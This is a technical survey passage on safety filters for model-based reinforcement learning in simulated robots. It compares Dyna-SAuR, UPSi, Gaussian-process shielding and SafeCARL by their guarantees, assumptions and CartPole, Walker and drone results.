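### How Dyna-SAuR works

Eisele and colleagues' algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and an initial set of real data. It then repeats five steps:

1. It trains an ensemble of seven networks on all real data so far. The certain region $\mathcal E$ contains the states and actions for which Infoprop's entropy is below a threshold. The certain safe set is the part of $\mathcal E$ where the state is not a failure.
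2. It trains a filter entirely inside the model. In half of the rollouts, the previous control policy proposes the actions, with some noise. In the other half, the proposals are pure noise, so the filter also has to cope with bad ones. A rollout fails as soon as it leaves the certain safe set.
3. It tests the filter in further rollouts, and stops training when their average length no longer improves.
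4. It trains a new control policy on real and simulated data. The robot takes 40,000 real steps, and the filter checks every action.
5. It adds the new real data to the old and returns to step 1. More data should enlarge the certain region, so the next filter can allow more.

In step 2, an uncertain prediction counts as a failure even if the simulated robot is still upright. The filter therefore learns to turn the robot back before it reaches the edge of the region where the model is certain. CMBPO's cap ends a rollout without counting it as a failure. Dyna-SAuR also has a limit on total uncertainty, which likewise only ends the rollout.

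The program stores both the action the control policy proposed and the action the robot took. The dynamics model learns from the action taken. The policy learns from the action it proposed, with a penalty for the distance between the two, so it gradually needs fewer corrections.

The filter works by dividing the possible actions in two. With each motor command scaled to lie between −1 and 1, it allows the actions that satisfy $w^\top a\ge b$ and replaces any other with the nearest allowed one. The filter's network outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, which determines the boundary:

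$$w=\frac{u}{\|u\|_2},\qquad b=(2\|u\|_2-1)\,\|w\|_1 .$$

For a cart with a single motor, $u=0.75$ allows forces from 0.5 to 1. If the policy proposes 0.2, the cart applies 0.5. With $u=0.25$, the allowed range widens to −0.5 to 1. A longer $u$ is stricter, so training includes a small penalty on its length to discourage unnecessary restrictions.

A single straight boundary between safe and unsafe actions is enough for control-affine dynamics, in which the effect of an action is proportional to its size. It would not be enough if steering hard left and steering hard right were both safe but everything in between was unsafe, because the filter would have to forbid one of the safe options.

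### From the filter's reward to a time to failure

The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step in the certain safe set and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ when it leaves. If it leaves after $T$ steps, its return is

$$G=\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1-2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this runs from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for never failing. Each additional step adds less to the return than the one before, so by Jensen's inequality the average return $Q$ is at most the return for the average $T$. Solving for the average gives

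$$\mathbb E[T]\ \ge\ \log_\gamma\frac{1-(1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}.$$

For a value of 90, the fraction is $(1-0.9)/2=0.05$, and $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99\approx298$, so the filter keeps the agent in the certain safe set for at least 298 steps on average. A value of 0 guarantees an average of 69 steps. Guaranteeing an average of 500 steps, the length of a full run in the experiments, would require a value of 98.7.

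An average value can be high even when some runs fail early. A filter that fails immediately in 5% of runs and never in the others also has a value of $0.95\times100-0.05\times100=90$. Calculating the bound requires the true value in the real environment, but Dyna-SAuR has only a network's estimate of the value in the model. If that estimate is too high, the calculated time to failure is too long.

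### Failures on CartPole and Walker

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart must carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without letting the pole tilt more than about 24 degrees. The system has four state dimensions and one motor. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state dimensions and six motors must walk without leaning too far or letting its body rise or sink too much. The upper height limit tests viability well because the robot cannot correct a jump in mid-air and must limit it before leaving the ground.

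Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods on CartPole and Walker over ten random seeds. The other methods were PPO-Lagrangian; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter without a dynamics model; and Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed on CartPole. Eisele and colleagues report that it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method on both tasks, although they show the other methods' failures only as curves. Dyna-SAuR had the highest return of the safe methods on CartPole and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return than all of them on both tasks.

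These counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps on CartPole and 4 million on Walker. A stabilising controller collected these data without safety constraints, and every second action was random. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison of later failures is reasonably fair. But a physical robot could suffer most of its damage during this initial phase.

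The initial data also cancel much of the saving in data that a learned model usually brings. The four million initial steps are 100 times what Dyna-SAuR collects in one round, and more than the 3 million that soft actor-critic needed to learn Ant in Janner and colleagues' comparison. Eisele and colleagues explain that the filter needs predicted outcomes for a large share of all six-motor actions in each state, which requires dense data. Recorded data from an existing controller could replace these initial steps if the recordings are varied enough.

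The region where the model is certain grew as intended on CartPole, and the final policy there went far beyond the initial data. It grew less on Walker, where the return stagnated. Eisele and colleagues regard this slow growth in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

They also changed parts of the filter one at a time. Learning $w$ and $b$ directly did not produce a reliable filter on either task. On CartPole, removing the penalty on $u$ lowered the return without making the filter less safe. Failures increased without extra rollouts from states shortly before earlier failures and from successful runs. None of these experiments removed the certainty requirement, so they do not show how much of the reduction in failures comes from keeping the robot where its model is reliable.

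### Does certainty in the model carry over to the environment?

A filter that works in the model protects the real robot only if the model is accurate throughout the certain region. Eisele and colleagues checked this on CartPole for the models from the first five rounds of one training run. They applied the same 32 actions, in both the model and the environment, to each state in a grid of 81 × 81 states over two slices of the state space. Every prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well outside the region, so the entropy threshold was cautious.

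This is more direct evidence than a low failure count, but it covers only single steps on a smooth, low-dimensional system. In each slice, two of the four state dimensions were fixed at zero, so the test did not include a fast cart with a tilting pole. There was no such test for Walker, whose feet strike the ground and whose dynamics are harder to learn.

Frauenknecht and colleagues state in their position paper that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee because it approximates viability by sampling. Dyna-SAuR also depends on Infoprop's entropy, which can fall when the networks disagree more clearly.

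### UPSi: planning with sets of possible states

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) introduces UPSi, which uses the same kind of ensemble but plans at every real step instead of training a filter in advance. UPSi looks for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. All states the robot could reach along the way must stay within the limits and the certain region. The final states must also lie in a terminal set, where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. The robot takes the first action, then UPSi plans again.

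UPSi represents the possible states at each step as an ellipsoid around the planned state. In one dimension, the rule for its half-width $r_n$ reduces to

$$r_{n+1}=|F|\,r_n+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma+e_n .$$

$F$ is the factor by which one step multiplies a deviation, $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma$ is the largest possible disturbance, and $e_n$ bounds the error from treating the dynamics as linear. With $F=1.1$, a disturbance of at most 2 centimetres and no linearisation error, the half-width is about 32 centimetres after ten steps, so the planned path must be at least that far from a wall. A feedback controller that pushes the robot back towards the planned path would reduce $F$ and allow the path to run closer to the wall.

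UPSi measures certainty by the Kalman gain from Infoprop's correction step, averaged over the state dimensions. If two networks predict 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1, the gain is 0.8. If the standard deviations are 0.1, the gain falls to 0.04, correctly indicating serious disagreement, even though Infoprop's entropy also falls. But averaging can hide one bad dimension. For a drone with 12 state dimensions, a gain of 0 in one and 1 in the others still averages 0.92.

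The main theorem guarantees that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach, provided that the disturbances have a known bound and the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how quickly they change. Inside the certain region, it also relies on Infoprop's assumptions that the networks share no bias and do not underestimate the noise. Keeping the robot safe over time also requires an initial controller that already keeps it safe in a small region and provides the first data.

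On CartPole, Frauenknecht and colleagues simulated 100,000 real trajectories, all of which stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids. For this test, they assumed that the required constants were known and that the model was in its certain region.

The version of UPSi tested during learning had no feedback controller, used a simpler rule for the ellipsoids and checked certainty only at the planned states. These simplifications break the formal guarantee. The tests used eight seeds on a pendulum, CartPole and a drone with 12 state dimensions and four inputs. UPSi's returns were similar to MBPO's. It had fewer violations, especially on CartPole and the drone, than an earlier filter that also used an ensemble but had no certainty requirement. This supports the certainty requirement, although the two filters also differ in other ways. UPSi's planning problem is still slow to solve, which is an obstacle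 to using it on a real robot.

### Shielding with Gaussian processes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) relies on a simple backup controller. The designer must supply this controller and an invariant set, a region that the robot never leaves while the controller is running. Before each action, the program predicts what would happen if the robot took the proposed action once and then switched to the backup controller for $N$ steps. If all predicted ellipsoids stay within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

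Each check may fail with probability $\epsilon_t$, and these probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon$ over a run. With $\epsilon_t=0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, the run is safe with probability at least 90%. The guarantee also requires a well-calibrated Gaussian process, continuous dynamics and nearly Gaussian predicted distributions.

A weakness of the calculation is that it sizes the ellipsoids using a one-dimensional normal distribution. For 99.99% confidence, they extend 3.7 standard deviations, but in four dimensions an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 99.2% of a normal distribution. The stated confidence is right for one straight limit at one step, but with several limits or steps, the risk of crossing a limit can exceed 0.01%.

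Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten tasks with five runs each and found no violations at the end of training, though some occurred early on, before the model was calibrated. On Hopper, the largest system, with 11 state dimensions and three motors, the backup controller acted at every step, so the robot never used its learned policy. It stood still and earned the full reward for staying upright. They attribute this to the limits of the backup controller and its invariant set, which is hard to compute for a robot with ground contact.

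### A margin from past errors

Ensembles and Gaussian processes both estimate how wrong a model might be. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, measure how wrong it has recently been. Their method, SafeCARL, starts from an approximate physical model and learns a correction that keeps the dynamics control-affine. The designer also provides a barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter picks the action closest to the planned one that satisfies

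$$h(\hat s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma_h)\,h(s_t)+S .$$

With $\gamma_h=0.7$, the predicted barrier value may fall by at most 70% in one step, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches the edge. The margin $S$ allows for model error. At $h=0.39$, the next value must be at least 0.117, or 0.167 with a margin of 0.05.

The margin $S$ comes from conformal prediction, which sorts past prediction errors and picks a value that most of them did not exceed. If 98% of past errors in the barrier condition were below 0.05, the margin is 0.05. SafeCARL raises the percentile after a miss (an error larger than the margin) and lowers it slightly after a smaller error. With a target of 2% misses, it takes 49 steps without a miss to undo the effect of one miss.

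Because the margin uses real outcomes, it can reveal an error that every network in an ensemble shares, but only after the error has happened. For example, a margin measured on slow turns can be too small for the first fast turn.

Zhou and colleagues' theorem treats the barrier condition as satisfied with at least 98% probability at each step. Ordinary conformal prediction supports this if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A robot that keeps learning and moving into new situations violates this assumption. The adaptive rule is designed to keep the long-run share of misses near 2%, but it doesn't guarantee a 2% limit on the chance of a miss at any particular step. Even if each step had an independent 2% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps would be 87%. A miss isn't necessarily a failure, because the barrier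 value can fall further than allowed and still be positive.

SafeCARL stayed safe in all 100 simulated runs on CartPole, while a version without the margin stayed safe in 19. On a quadrotor with nine state dimensions and four inputs, SafeCARL stayed safe in 98 runs and the version without the margin in none. Zhou and colleagues gave the method a physical model with the wrong mass and no wind, so most of the dynamics were known from the start. Solving for a safe action took less than half a millisecond on average because the control-affine form keeps the problem simple.

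### Guarantees and system size

| Method | What the theory guarantees | What it requires | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | No rigorous guarantee | Definition of failure; large initial dataset | Walker, 17 state dimensions |
| UPSi | Predicted sets contain every state the robot can reach | Known bounds on noise and smoothness; no shared bias in the certain region; initial safe controller | Drone, 12 (simplified version, without the guarantee) |
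| Gaussian process shielding | A run is safe with a chosen probability | Backup controller and invariant set; calibrated, nearly Gaussian predictions | Hopper, 11 (backup controller acted at every step) |
| SafeCARL | The barrier condition holds with a chosen probability at each step | Approximate physical model; barrier function; exchangeable errors | Quadrotor, 9 |

Dyna-SAuR has the weakest guarantee of the four methods but handled the largest system. It is the only one shown to filter a learned policy on a system about as complex as CMBPO's robots, which were comparable to Walker. All the results come from simulation. Even so, the filters try to prevent each individual failure, which CMBPO's limit on expected cost does not do.

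### How far can the certain region grow?

Like other forms of pessimism, a filter that forbids uncertain actions limits what the robot can learn. In Dyna-SAuR, the permitted region grows because data from near its edge improve predictions just beyond it, but the robot does not choose its actions to expand the region.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that explores deliberately. It follows only plans that are safe and lead back to a known safe set under every dynamics model still consistent with the data. From these plans, it picks one that would reach an informative state under at least one of those models. The robot learns from that state if it gets there, and if it ends up elsewhere, it learns about the dynamics from the deviation.

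Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays safe and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time. The robot also never needs a reset to a starting position, which the other methods' experiments rely on. The proof uses Gaussian processes and, like ActSafe's, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics.

The set of certified policies can expand only to safe policies that are connected to it by a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a robot can safely stop in front of a gap or jump across it, but would fall in if it made a shorter jump. A robot that makes only certified jumps will never learn that it could reach the other side.
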